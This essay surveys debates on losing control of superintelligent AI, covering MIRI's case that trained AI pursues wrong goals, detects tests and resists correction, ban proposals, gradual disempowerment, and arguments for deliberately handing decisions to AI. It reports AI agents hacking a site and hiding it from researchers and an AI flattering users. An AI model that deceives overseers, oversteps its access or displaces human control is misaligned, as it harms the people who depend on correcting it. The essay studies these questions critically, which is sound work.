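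This route faces at least two difficulties. Someone has to write the specification, and a rule like "never mislead the operators" is much harder to express in mathematics than a list of permitted commands. It is also very hard to prove things about today's neural networks, because their inner workings are as opaque as Erden described. Aguirre thinks it would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices. His conclusion is best read as a claim about current methods and incentives, and it would need revising if those changed.

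### Why MIRI expects the wrong goals

In the same interview, Aguirre said that because people won't be able to control a superintelligence, "we probably have to have alignment if we're going to survive". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, argues that nobody knows how to achieve alignment. This separate argument would hold even if a superintelligence thought no faster than a person.

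MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) first argues that AI will not stall at about human level. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to multiply an AI's computing power by ten. MIRI then claims that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.

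The reason is that developers train an AI by rewarding good performance instead of writing its goals into it. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, therefore describes AI as "grown" rather than "crafted" in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025).

Suppose a city trains an AI to run its power grid and rewards it when complaints fall. The AI might come to care about the residents, or only about the number of complaints. Either way, it would behave the same during training, because the only way to reduce complaints is to keep the lights on. But if the city later puts it in charge of the telephone network as well, an AI that cares only about the number of complaints can reduce them to zero by cutting off the phones.

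Evolution provides a precedent of sorts. It favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar gave them energy. That liking served its purpose well until people became intelligent enough to invent sweeteners with no calories.

Engineers normally deal with surprises like this by learning from their mistakes. When a bridge falls down, they work out why and build the next one differently. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent people from correcting it, so they would have no chance to apply the lesson. Testing is of limited help, because in a safe test the AI couldn't take over even if it tried, and developers need to know what it would do when it could. MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

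### A reply, and MIRI's answer

Joe Carlsmith takes the same difficulty seriously but thinks that people can solve it, and *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes how. Developers would first train an AI to follow instructions in situations where it has no real chance of going rogue, check carefully that it does, and make sure that it isn't just pretending in order to pass. They would then study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another, until they had good grounds to expect it to keep following instructions where it could go rogue. Finally, they would give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

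This plan answers both halves of MIRI's argument. Developers do all their learning where mistakes are survivable, so they don't need a second attempt at the dangerous stage. Their target is also easier than MIRI's wording suggests, because an AI that reliably follows instructions has to refrain from seizing power but doesn't have to share everything that people value.

MIRI's researchers would reply that the plan fails at the two steps on which the rest depends. A sufficiently capable AI will probably recognise a test and know how it is supposed to behave. And an AI that becomes much more capable gains options that none of the earlier tests included, as the grid AI did when it acquired the phones, so a long record of good behaviour may be weak evidence of how it will behave once it has them. Developers hope to use AI to do much of the necessary research, but Soares, who discussed the idea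 in an interview with Jim Rutt, considers that risky too. An AI good enough to solve the problem might already be dangerous, and people would have to judge whether its solution was sound.

Some researchers who are more hopeful than MIRI share part of this concern. Geoffrey, whom Reed (2026) interviewed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, runs Resolution, a new nonprofit that pursues neglected safety research. He thinks the leading companies' combined plans could work, but he says nobody has a strong argument that they will. He also expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence.

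MIRI has a good case that success in tests is weak evidence about a superintelligence. It is harder to conclude from this that failure is "very likely". The grid example shows that several goals can fit the same training, but it doesn't show how often training would produce a dangerous one. That depends on facts about neural networks that nobody has established, and this uncertainty should make people less confident of both failure and success.

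### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

*Control Inversion* doesn't recommend any policy, but many people who agree with it do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre directs, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed and 5% supported the status quo.

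The word "controllably" makes the first condition very demanding. An AI that everyone agreed was benevolent would not meet it if nobody could overrule the AI. If Aguirre is right, only something like the verified route could meet the condition, and a prohibition that sounds temporary might last for generations. The statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

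MIRI has gone further and proposed an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI. Because the parties wouldn't trust one another, inspectors would track advanced AI chips and check how they were being used. The agreement would also stop some research, since better methods could let a developer reach superintelligence without exceeding the limit.

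In Rutt's conversation with Soares, the proposal was compared to banning uranium enrichment. Enriching uranium requires specialised equipment that other countries can look for, and developing AI currently requires large numbers of chips that only a handful of companies can make. Rutt still tentatively thought the proposal was a mistake.

ControlAI is trying to build political support, and its *Superintelligent AI* lists more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers who back its campaign, including Viscount Camrose, a former UK minister for AI. The group says it has briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries. Support for a campaign is still far from a law, and the list includes no lawmakers from the United States, China or Taiwan, the three countries that matter most to a chip-based agreement.

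ControlAI defines superintelligent AI as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation, which makes it nearly true by definition that nobody could control it. The definition also leaves out the possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on, an AI that is extremely capable but has little power because people chose not to give it more.

### From "uncontrollable" to "must not be built"

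Someone who accepts everything Aguirre says about control would want a ban only if they also believed that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be disastrous and that a ban could hold.

Aguirre's own comparison shows why the first of these needs an argument. He said in the interview that parents try hard to keep their children safe, but nobody thinks the children control them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains that supporters of a ban don't expect such protection from an AI, because they think one pursuing its own goals would sooner or later divert resources that people need to stay alive. This is convincing if the AI is indifferent to people, and much less so if it cares about them, so the case for disaster depends heavily on MIRI's claim about goals. But a person who wasn't certain that MIRI was right, and put the chance of extinction at one in ten, could still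 reasonably oppose taking the risk.

Another way to support the premise is to count the loss of control as a disaster in itself. Keep the Future Human accepts that a superintelligence might treat people well, but says the future "would belong to it, not us". People will weigh that loss differently. A patient with an incurable disease, for example, might gladly trade some of humanity's independence for a cure.

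Aguirre answers that patients wouldn't have to choose. He favours "Tool AI", which avoids combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and can do little else. He admits, though, that some abilities may be hard to get without building a general system first, so nobody can yet say how much people would lose under a ban.

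*Control Inversion* doesn't try to settle whether a ban could hold, which depends on politics and inspection. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told Clearer Thinking that most of the biggest AI companies are on record as trying to build superintelligence, so a ban would have to stop some very rich organisations from pursuing their stated goal. *Who Can Say No?* cites the missile inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1987 as a precedent for checking on a rival. Governments could also try deterrence, by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close to superintelligence. Mowshowitz examines this approach in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. It would need no treaty, but a mistaken attack could start a war.

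A ban that held only in some places might do harm. If the more careful developers obeyed it and the others moved their work somewhere out of sight, the first superintelligence would come from the people least likely to make it safe. But even a ban that eventually collapsed would be worth having if it delayed superintelligence by ten years and researchers used the time to work out how to verify such systems or give them reliable goals.

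## The case that obedient AI would still leave humans without control

Supporters of a ban want to protect people from AI that nobody can command, but some researchers think people could also lose their say over the future to fully obedient AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they can't run without them. People exert some control openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and the rest comes from being needed. An employer has to pay enough for workers to turn up, and a government has to keep its taxpayers and soldiers reasonably willing to cooperate. If AI can do the work, people can still vote and choose what to buy, but they lose the bargaining power that came from being needed.

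The argument is least obvious for culture. Movements that harm their followers have usually struggled to last, because they needed healthy followers to spread them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost died out. If AI can write a movement's songs, run its channels and answer its converts' questions, the movement can spread even if it harms its followers.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

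Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, with £60 billion from taxes on wages, £20 billion from companies and £20 billion from everything else. Every AI in this example does exactly what its owner asks.

The loss of control starts in places like an insurance company, where a clerk can settle a claim for £20 and an AI can do it for £2. The manager is free to keep the clerks, but the company's premiums will then be higher than its rivals'. Customers can pay extra for a human, and a few will, but most people buying car insurance choose the cheapest policy.

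Once the same thing has happened in most trades, taxes on wages bring in only £12 billion, while companies that run on AI make enormous profits and pay £100 billion. The government has £132 billion to spend, more than before, but only 9% of it comes from people's work. If the finance minister taxed these companies more and gave the money to citizens, they could move to a country with lower rates. If a tenth of them left, the Treasury would lose almost as much as all the country's workers pay, so the minister will probably listen to what the companies want.

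Workers used to be able to threaten the government too, by striking. A month-long general strike would once have cost it £5 billion in wage taxes and stopped the factories, but now it would cost £1 billion and stop very little. Voters can still vote the government out, but the next one will have the same budget and the same worry about companies leaving.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to those of oil states like Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which don't depend on their citizens' labour and so have less reason to look after them. The paper overstates the comparison by saying that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is hardly true of Saudi Arabia. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a healthy democracy, but it was one before it found the oil. That fits the paper's advice to tax AI use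 now, before governments lose the incentive to do so.

Votes give people power even when they have little economic leverage. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and have no jobs to strike from, yet politicians court them because they vote. This power lasts at least while the losing side accepts the result. But losers accept results partly because soldiers, police officers and clerks might refuse to help them stay in power, and an obedient AI police force would not refuse its commander. A general could insist on keeping human soldiers, but might then face a neighbouring country whose forces react much faster.

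The last step takes place inside ministries, where officials let AI draft legislation because it does the job well. An official who insisted on working through every draft would be like Aguirre's slow chief executive, and other governments would finish first. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a result in which elections still take place and representatives still approve laws, but AI systems make the real choices through recommendations that people can't understand. The paper gives a timeline of about thirty years, but its account is conceptual, so the figure is a guess.

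Losing control in one area also speeds up its loss in the others. A government that depends on AI companies will tend to write rules that suit them, and more workers will lose their jobs as a result. People without wages have less money for newspapers, unions and campaigns, so more of what they read comes from AI run by others, and they may come to see this as normal.

They may also forget how to do the work. Researchers at MIT have modelled a community in which people get good advice from AI and put less effort into learning for themselves. Each person benefits from the advice, but the community's shared knowledge depends on that effort. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off. The community also has to keep its shared knowledge above a tipping point.

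All this would be reversible for a long time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the loss as permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. In the example, the voters could probably still reverse course when the clerks lose their jobs and probably couldn't once the police are machines, but no step in between looks like the last chance.

### What people would lose

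Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three things that "disempowerment" can mean:

- Domination: AI has illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

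Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, writes about AI that seizes power and doesn't care about human flourishing. Even on those assumptions, he finds that the three need different amounts of further argument.

AI systems strong enough to control people could plausibly dominate them, meaning they could give people orders, but it is less clear that they would choose to. They would need to be strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to want human labour or fear human resistance, and Bales isn't sure that this "Goldilocks zone" exists. Force would also have to work better for them than trade, and powerful countries often find that trade suits them better than war.

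Incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend more on the AI's goals. An AI designed only to advise on one share purchase within the next minute has no use for the world's farmland, but one with the goal of making as much money as possible indefinitely might take everything people need. Disenfranchisement could be milder, since humans might keep the Earth and live well on it while AI settled the rest of the galaxy without consulting them. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI is vastly more capable than people and has unlimited ambitions, but that the arguments for expecting such AI are speculative, and he calls the matter "unsettled".

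Bales's doubts carry over only partly to obedient AI. In the tax example, citizens lose their influence over where the country goes even though no AI has grand ambitions. They needn't be incapacitated and might be comfortable, and if anyone dominates them, it is the people who own the AI or command the police. Bales mentions in a footnote that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to, but leaves that possibility for others to model. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues therefore doesn't need his assumption about ambitious AI, but it does need competition to be harsh enough that people keep giving up influence they don't want to lose.

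### A smooth takeoff that still ends badly

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, tries to grant the optimists nearly everything. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, goes smoothly. The essay assumes that:

- governments can't agree on a global halt;
- superintelligence is fairly likely to be somewhat nice;
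- experiments on near-human AI teach developers a good deal about slightly stronger systems;
- people use AI they can control to build defences against any system that tries to race ahead and take over;
- the Earth has protected status, and something like property rights survives;
- nobody fully solves alignment before groups of powerful, partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system.

The author still expects most biological humans to die, or die out, within about 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 very unrealistic. The reason is natural selection. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and some of them, along with their copies, will want to spread as fast as they can. If no authority can stop them, they will end up with most of the resources, however kind the first generation was.

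A small advantage in growth rate is enough for a minority of AIs to become the majority. Suppose 99% of AIs expand by 5% a year and 1% expand by 15%. After about 50 years the two groups are the same size, and after a century the fast growers make up 99% of the total. These rates are only illustrative, and AIs that think hundreds of times faster than people might reach that point much sooner.

The author came to see the temptation while playing *Factorio*, a video game about building factories on an alien planet to get home. The only oil the author could find lay under a colony of natives. They went to some trouble to find oil elsewhere, but noticed how much easier it would be if the colony weren't there.

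Much of this argument depends on no authority being able to restrain the fast growers. The essay accepts that superintelligences that cared about people could solve the problem by agreeing on a permanent safeguard before the others outgrew them. One commenter points out that if a well-defended region can't be conquered, the slower side would survive but lose the rest of the universe. The author doesn't claim much confidence in the argument, and the selection step seems much more solid than the number of decades.

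The essay assumes partly aligned AI, so it doesn't directly show that obedient AI would be dangerous. Another commenter extends the argument to obedient AI by pointing out that humans ran the colonial empires. If a few people commanded obedient superintelligences and everyone else had nothing to bargain with, everyone else could suffer even if those few people weren't unusually cruel.

### Would people see it coming?

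*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, asks why anyone would let this happen. A few dozen people run the few countries and companies that own the leading AI. If their AI is aligned, it can advise them truthfully and would warn them if they were about to lose power, which people with power generally want to keep.

A warning is of limited use to someone who can't afford to act on it alone. Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether to keep human officials in charge or hand their work to AI, and the numbers show how well each country does:

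| | B keeps its officials | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its officials | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A hands over | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Countries A and B would both prefer that they each keep their officials in charge than that they each hand control to AI. But each country does better by handing over control, whatever the other does, and an honest adviser would have to tell it so.

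*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that countries face this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation possible. Suppose each country keeps its officials for as long as the other does, and hands over to AI for good if the other ever breaks the deal. With a 90% chance after each round that there will be another, a country that keeps the deal can expect a total payoff of 30, and one that breaks it can expect 22. If the chance is only 30%, keeping the deal is worth about 4.3 and breaking it about 4.9. Cooperation is the better choice whenever the chance is above 50%. So the two sides disagree about whether a country that falls behind gets another turn. In ordinary economic competition it nearly always does, since a country can trail its neighbours for decades without disappearing, but in a military race between superintelligences it might not.

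Ordinary citizens have less power to strike such deals. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that competition could produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares this to the situation of monkeys whose forest lies next to a human city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human advocates. These advocates can see that other people are pursuing growth and security at the monkeys' expense, but they lack the power to stop it.

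People may not want truthful advisers either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. In some conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages in full, with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them with little or no change. Some users later regretted sending them, and one said of the messages, "it wasn't me".

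Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, users rated those with a moderate or severe risk more favorably than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different kinds of users were leaving ratings. The study is about individuals, so it can't show whether society is losing control, but it does suggest that a company competing for users' approval has some reason to sell them an adviser that flatters them.

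### Owners, laws and revolts

Another objection is that people would own the AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI earns no wages, all the income it produces goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI earned wages, people could tax those wages at more than 50%. A commenter on the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper adds that shareholders already know very little about what their companies do and still get most of the benefit.

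Shareholders can safely be this ignorant because courts, auditors and regulators protect them, and those protections depend on the state. If the state stops answering to people, a share certificate may be worth only what the state chooses. Owning something in name can also give the owner very little control over it. For example, the British tax authority collects revenue for His Majesty, who has almost no say in how the government spends it.

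Most people also own few shares or none. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this and concludes that the likelier danger is extreme concentration of power in a few people's hands. Its author guesses that if alignment is solved, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it offers much less to citizens with no shares, because others would govern them in either case.

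People could also use the law to keep certain decisions for themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for holding AI agents liable, expects political remedies to work because humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. They can do so today, which is a strong reason to pass such laws soon. But a law that requires a human to sign every judgment or budget gives people little control if AI has written all the options. A government worried about its rivals may also quietly relax the law.

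Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this argument leaves out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but ignore feedback that would slow the decline. People who lose their jobs organise, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood's writers did when they struck for limits on AI in 2023. Skilled professionals may organise better than weavers could. Countries also differ, and the European Union's stronger protections for workers might reduce the harm, so Jedlička doubts that every country would follow the same path.

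Jedlička is surely right that people would fight back, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives this too little space. According to him, its main answer is that AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution. But resistance works best while employers and governments still need the people resisting. The writers could strike because studios had no other way to get scripts. Jedlička also notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His evidence makes it unlikely that people would lose power without resisting, but it doesn't show who would win. Much may depend on whether they resist before their labour stops mattering.

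### Measuring the drift

To gauge how far humans have lost control, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring who can settle a decision, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They call a group a decisive coalition if its members can together determine the outcome, and a minimal one if the loss of any member would end that power. They track how these coalitions are distributed, how small they are and who is in them.

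In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AIs replace two members, only one of the ten is entirely human, but those three humans can still outvote the AIs. Replacing just one more member leaves no all-human coalition and lets the three AIs settle any question by themselves.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways humans can lose influence. Humans can leave decision-making roles, AI can gain votes, or AI can control which options reach the voters. The third is the hardest to spot. If a committee of five humans chose between two plans that an AI had selected, an observer counting the members would see only humans. In the model's end state, one minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a single human dictator, so the end state covers concentrated human power as well as rule by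 AI, and an observer would have to check who was in the coalition to tell which it was.

Simpler measures already exist on a public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, which collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that figures on AI use don't distinguish uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. A programmer whose AI writes all the code may have lost control of the project or may be building things that once needed a team. The piece suggests interviewing the people involved as well as counting them.

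Moon and Boudreaux's most practical proposal is to test whether an organisation could put people back in charge. A ministry could have its officials prepare one budget a year without AI. If they took three times as long, the ministry would know how much taking back control would slow its work. Failure to produce a budget at all would show that the ministry's power to overrule the AI was mainly formal.

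## The case for handing decisions to AI on purpose, and the objections to it

A ministry that could no longer produce a budget without AI might decide to retrain its officials. Some people would advise against this because they think human control will end, or should end, and that planners should focus on shaping what replaces it.

A LessWrong commenter made a short version of the argument under Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #161 Part 2: Every Debate on AI* (2026). Mowshowitz had quoted Michael Druggan, an enthusiast for superintelligence, as a reminder that people with such views exist. The commenter found the quotation obviously sensible, provided Druggan was describing a world that already had superintelligence and wasn't urging anyone to create it. The commenter doubted that people in such a world should still decide economic policy and law, because if several superintelligences were changing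 the economy at their own speed, having "excruciatingly slow humans 'in control' seems unworkable".

In another online discussion, Mitchell Porter argues that superintelligence would do most of the ruling even if humans were nominally in charge, because it would do most of the thinking behind each decision. That doesn't quite follow. Hospital trustees leave most of the thinking to their surgeons and still have the final say, though a minister might find a superintelligence's reasoning much harder to understand than trustees find a surgeon's.

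### Predicting the end of control and wanting it

Someone can believe that human control will end without believing that it ought to end, or the reverse, but people often treat the prediction and the value judgement as one claim.

David Duvenaud, for example, treats the end of human influence as a real possibility and a disaster. When a commenter suggested that people might be less bothered by sharing control with AIs if they came to see AIs as people too, Duvenaud asked whether this was "just complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over". By contrast, according to another commenter, Druggan hopes that humans and superintelligence will live together peacefully but thinks superintelligence is valuable enough to justify the risk of extinction.

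Someone who thinks human control will probably end may want to influence what comes next even if they regard that end as a tragedy, just as people write wills without looking forward to death. But unlike death, the end of human control may be avoidable if enough people try to prevent it. Planners who treated it as settled would make it more likely.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early proposal for what should replace control, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asks what goal people should give a superintelligence if they knew how to give it one. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would obey him but not help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

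Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act on those wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky expected some of the predictions to be poor, so he proposed three measures of how far to trust them:

- Distance: how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.
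- Spread: how unpredictable the wish is.
- Muddle: how far the person contradicts themselves, like someone who will complain whether or not they get a banana.

The AI would need much stronger agreement to push people towards a particular future than to keep them out of one. Suppose there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. The AI would also weigh how strong and consistent people's wishes are, so a strong and consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might block a weak and muddled one held by 60%. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

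Yudkowsky says that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. He makes an exception for superintelligence, though, because he thinks a genie that grants Fred a fatal wish after Fred has told it to stop arguing has more or less murdered him. The exception is reasonable for fatal wishes, but it also lets an AI make the politician's claim about any other decision. Fred can't check what a wiser Fred would say, so he can't tell an honest prediction from an invented one.

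Yudkowsky considered choosing the goal moderately difficult, but much easier than designing any fixed goal that wouldn't lead an AI to wipe people out. His institute later became MIRI, which now wants nobody to build a superintelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Helm still thought the only lasting solution might be to make an AI want what people want before it improved itself beyond human control.

### A mother instead of an assistant

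Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has made a similar proposal with less theory. He wants AI to care for people as a mother cares for her baby. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts such an AI with an obedient assistant, and raises the question of whether keeping AI is like raising a tiger cub that will grow up and eat its owners.

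Hinton repeated the proposal on 20 October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. He said AI could plausibly surpass people at almost all intellectual tasks within a decade, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). He told a newspaper there that developers should make AI systems "so they really care about us", and that otherwise "we're toast".

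A month earlier, Hinton had explained why intelligence alone wouldn't be enough. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, describes his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that it should get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. In Yudkowsky's terms, it would know that the diamond was in box B, but it would hand over box B only if it cared about Fred. Hinton says that the main concern of today's systems is to achieve whatever goal people give them.

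Hinton expects a very benevolent superintelligence to take control from people only when it had to, but adds that if it were much smarter than them it would often do so anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done". People would then be like a baby, who can get fed by crying but has no say in where the family lives. Unlike babies, who grow up and take over their own affairs, people in Hinton's picture might depend on the AI for ever.

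Developers would also have to create an instinct that mothers already have, and Hinton himself asks whether it would last in a system that could rewrite its own code. It might, because an AI that cared about people would have a reason to keep caring, just as a mother who loved her child would refuse a pill that made her stop. But this only protects against changes whose effects the AI can foresee. A long series of improvements that each look harmless could still gradually weaken the instinct.

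Hinton doesn't seem to be relying on care alone. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that days before the festival he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

### The argument from virtue, competence and speed

The fullest recent case for a deliberate handoff is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) by Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. It claims that "the best future for humanity involves us being disempowered in some sense". Voters already hand most decisions to elected representatives, and the essay argues that handing them to wise AIs could work even better.

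The first of the essay's three reasons is virtue. It argues that evolution shaped people without regard for morality, while developers can aim directly for compassion and honesty, so there is much less of a limit on how good an AI could be. It describes today's models as already nicer and more reflective than people, and its author would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. That is generous to present systems. Ma notes that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also conspired to hide what they had done from human researchers, and an AI may answer a moral question thoughtfully and still cheat on a task.

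The second reason is that AI might be better than humans at solving the problems a world with superintelligence would face, such as sharing out the resources of space without wasting most of them on competition, or protecting a civilisation from small groups with enormously destructive technology. The third is that some of these decisions might have to be made faster than any human could manage.

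Bentham's Bulldog rejects the compromise of letting people decide with an AI's advice, except as a temporary measure, arguing that a beginner who could veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make him play worse. The comparison fits decisions where everyone has the same goal, as the beginner and Carlsen both want to win. But many political decisions are about which goals to pursue, and there a veto lets people reject a goal they don't want.

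The essay answers that people are often wrong about what to want. Almost every past society tolerated cruelty that now seems obvious, and it would be suspicious if the present one were the first exception. The author's examples of possible blind spots are the suffering of wild animals and the treatment of digital minds, meaning AIs that can have experiences. The author expects that most people would ignore a superintelligence that advised them to take either seriously.

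For this reason, the AIs in charge should be able to revise their moral views instead of copying today's. Philosophers still disagree about very large questions. Suppose someone created a billion people whose lives each had a welfare of 5, on a scale where 0 is a life barely worth living. Totalists add up welfare, so they would count this as a gain of 5 billion. Critical-level theorists first subtract a threshold from the welfare of each new life, so with a threshold of 10 they would count it as a loss of 5 billion. The author wants AIs to find the right answer if there is one, and otherwise to act on a compromise among the views people would hold after careful reflection.

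Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world nobody steers by moral values would achieve less than 10% of the compromise's value. The argument depends heavily on these guesses. If the best world scores 100, an unsteered, human-run world scores less than 1. Suppose also that a handoff either reaches the best world or fails.

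| Value of a human-run future | Value of a failed handoff | Chance of success that a handoff needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | -100 | about 51% |
| 50 | -100 | 75% |

Someone who shared the author's low opinion of a human-run future, and thought the worst outcome was an empty universe, could accept a handoff that was 99% likely to fail. This reasoning doesn't apply to anyone who thinks people would do fairly well by themselves, or that a bad handoff could fill the universe with suffering.

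### Six conditions

The author doesn't recommend gambling on such odds, and sets six conditions that AI should meet before people hand over most critical decisions:

- Alignment: people have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, either from consistently good behaviour when they could have misbehaved or from research into their inner workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: the AIs want to find moral truths, sometimes disagree with people, and change their minds when the evidence changes.
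- No lock-in: they don't try to make their current values permanent without a very good reason.
- Coherence: their preferences stay fairly stable and change only for good reasons, which isn't true of current models.
- Intelligence: they are capable enough for the decisions in question, and people transfer most decisions only after the AIs show immense superiority.
- Testing: they have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then served for a time as advisers on high-stakes decisions.

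The conditions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the argument from speed. Decisions would come too fast for people during the takeoff, when AI was improving most quickly. An AI could hardly have finished a long period of testing by then, and its immediate predecessor's record might be little guide to how it would behave. If people waited until AI met all six conditions, they might have to make the most urgent decisions themselves.

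Bentham's Bulldog suggests carrying out the handoff by giving digital minds political rights, which would eventually let them outvote people because there would be so many of them. But these voters would include any minds people had created, not only the wise ones that had met the conditions. In a country of 40 million voters, a company that ran 41 million copies of its own model could win every election. The proposal would therefore depend almost completely on tight rules about who may create AIs, which Bentham's Bulldog also wants.

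A deliberate handoff would also require someone to make a choice. The author expects that even a gradual handoff would involve distinct decisions, such as whether to give AI control of the legal system, and that people could check the conditions at each one. Those who fear drift doubt that these decisions would be easy to recognise.

### Would a good handoff still wrong people?

Most people would object to even a dictator who governed well, and they might object to AI rule for the same reason. Bentham's Bulldog replies that keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise far more beings. Digital minds might eventually vastly outnumber people, and a system that denied them any say would then exclude nearly everyone. At that scale, even a small chance that such minds can have experiences would matter. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, also thinks people may have responsibilities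 to intelligent machines, and finds disturbing echoes of colonialism in how people exploit them. But a duty to treat digital minds decently doesn't require putting them in charge. People could protect them by law or create fewer of them.

The author also offers a compromise in which humans keep full control of the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people care much more about the Earth than about distant galaxies, so they would give up little they want. They would still need some assurance that the AIs would respect the border. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, the protected Earth lies beside an economy whose methods of coordination are beyond ordinary humans, which is one reason to doubt that such a border would last.

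Finally, Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that taking part in government is valuable only because it leads to better decisions, arguing that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should vote on how to treat it. A participant in the 2022 forum discussion *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* argued that officials already make the big decisions, so an ordinary person isn't in control either way and might as well have an AI that decides well.

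Handing decisions to AI raises the question of whether losing control is bad in itself. Suppose two towns build the same school in the same place. In one, the residents argue for a year and then vote, while in the other, an AI correctly predicts how the residents would vote and builds the school at once. If the second town has lost nothing, control matters only for its effects.

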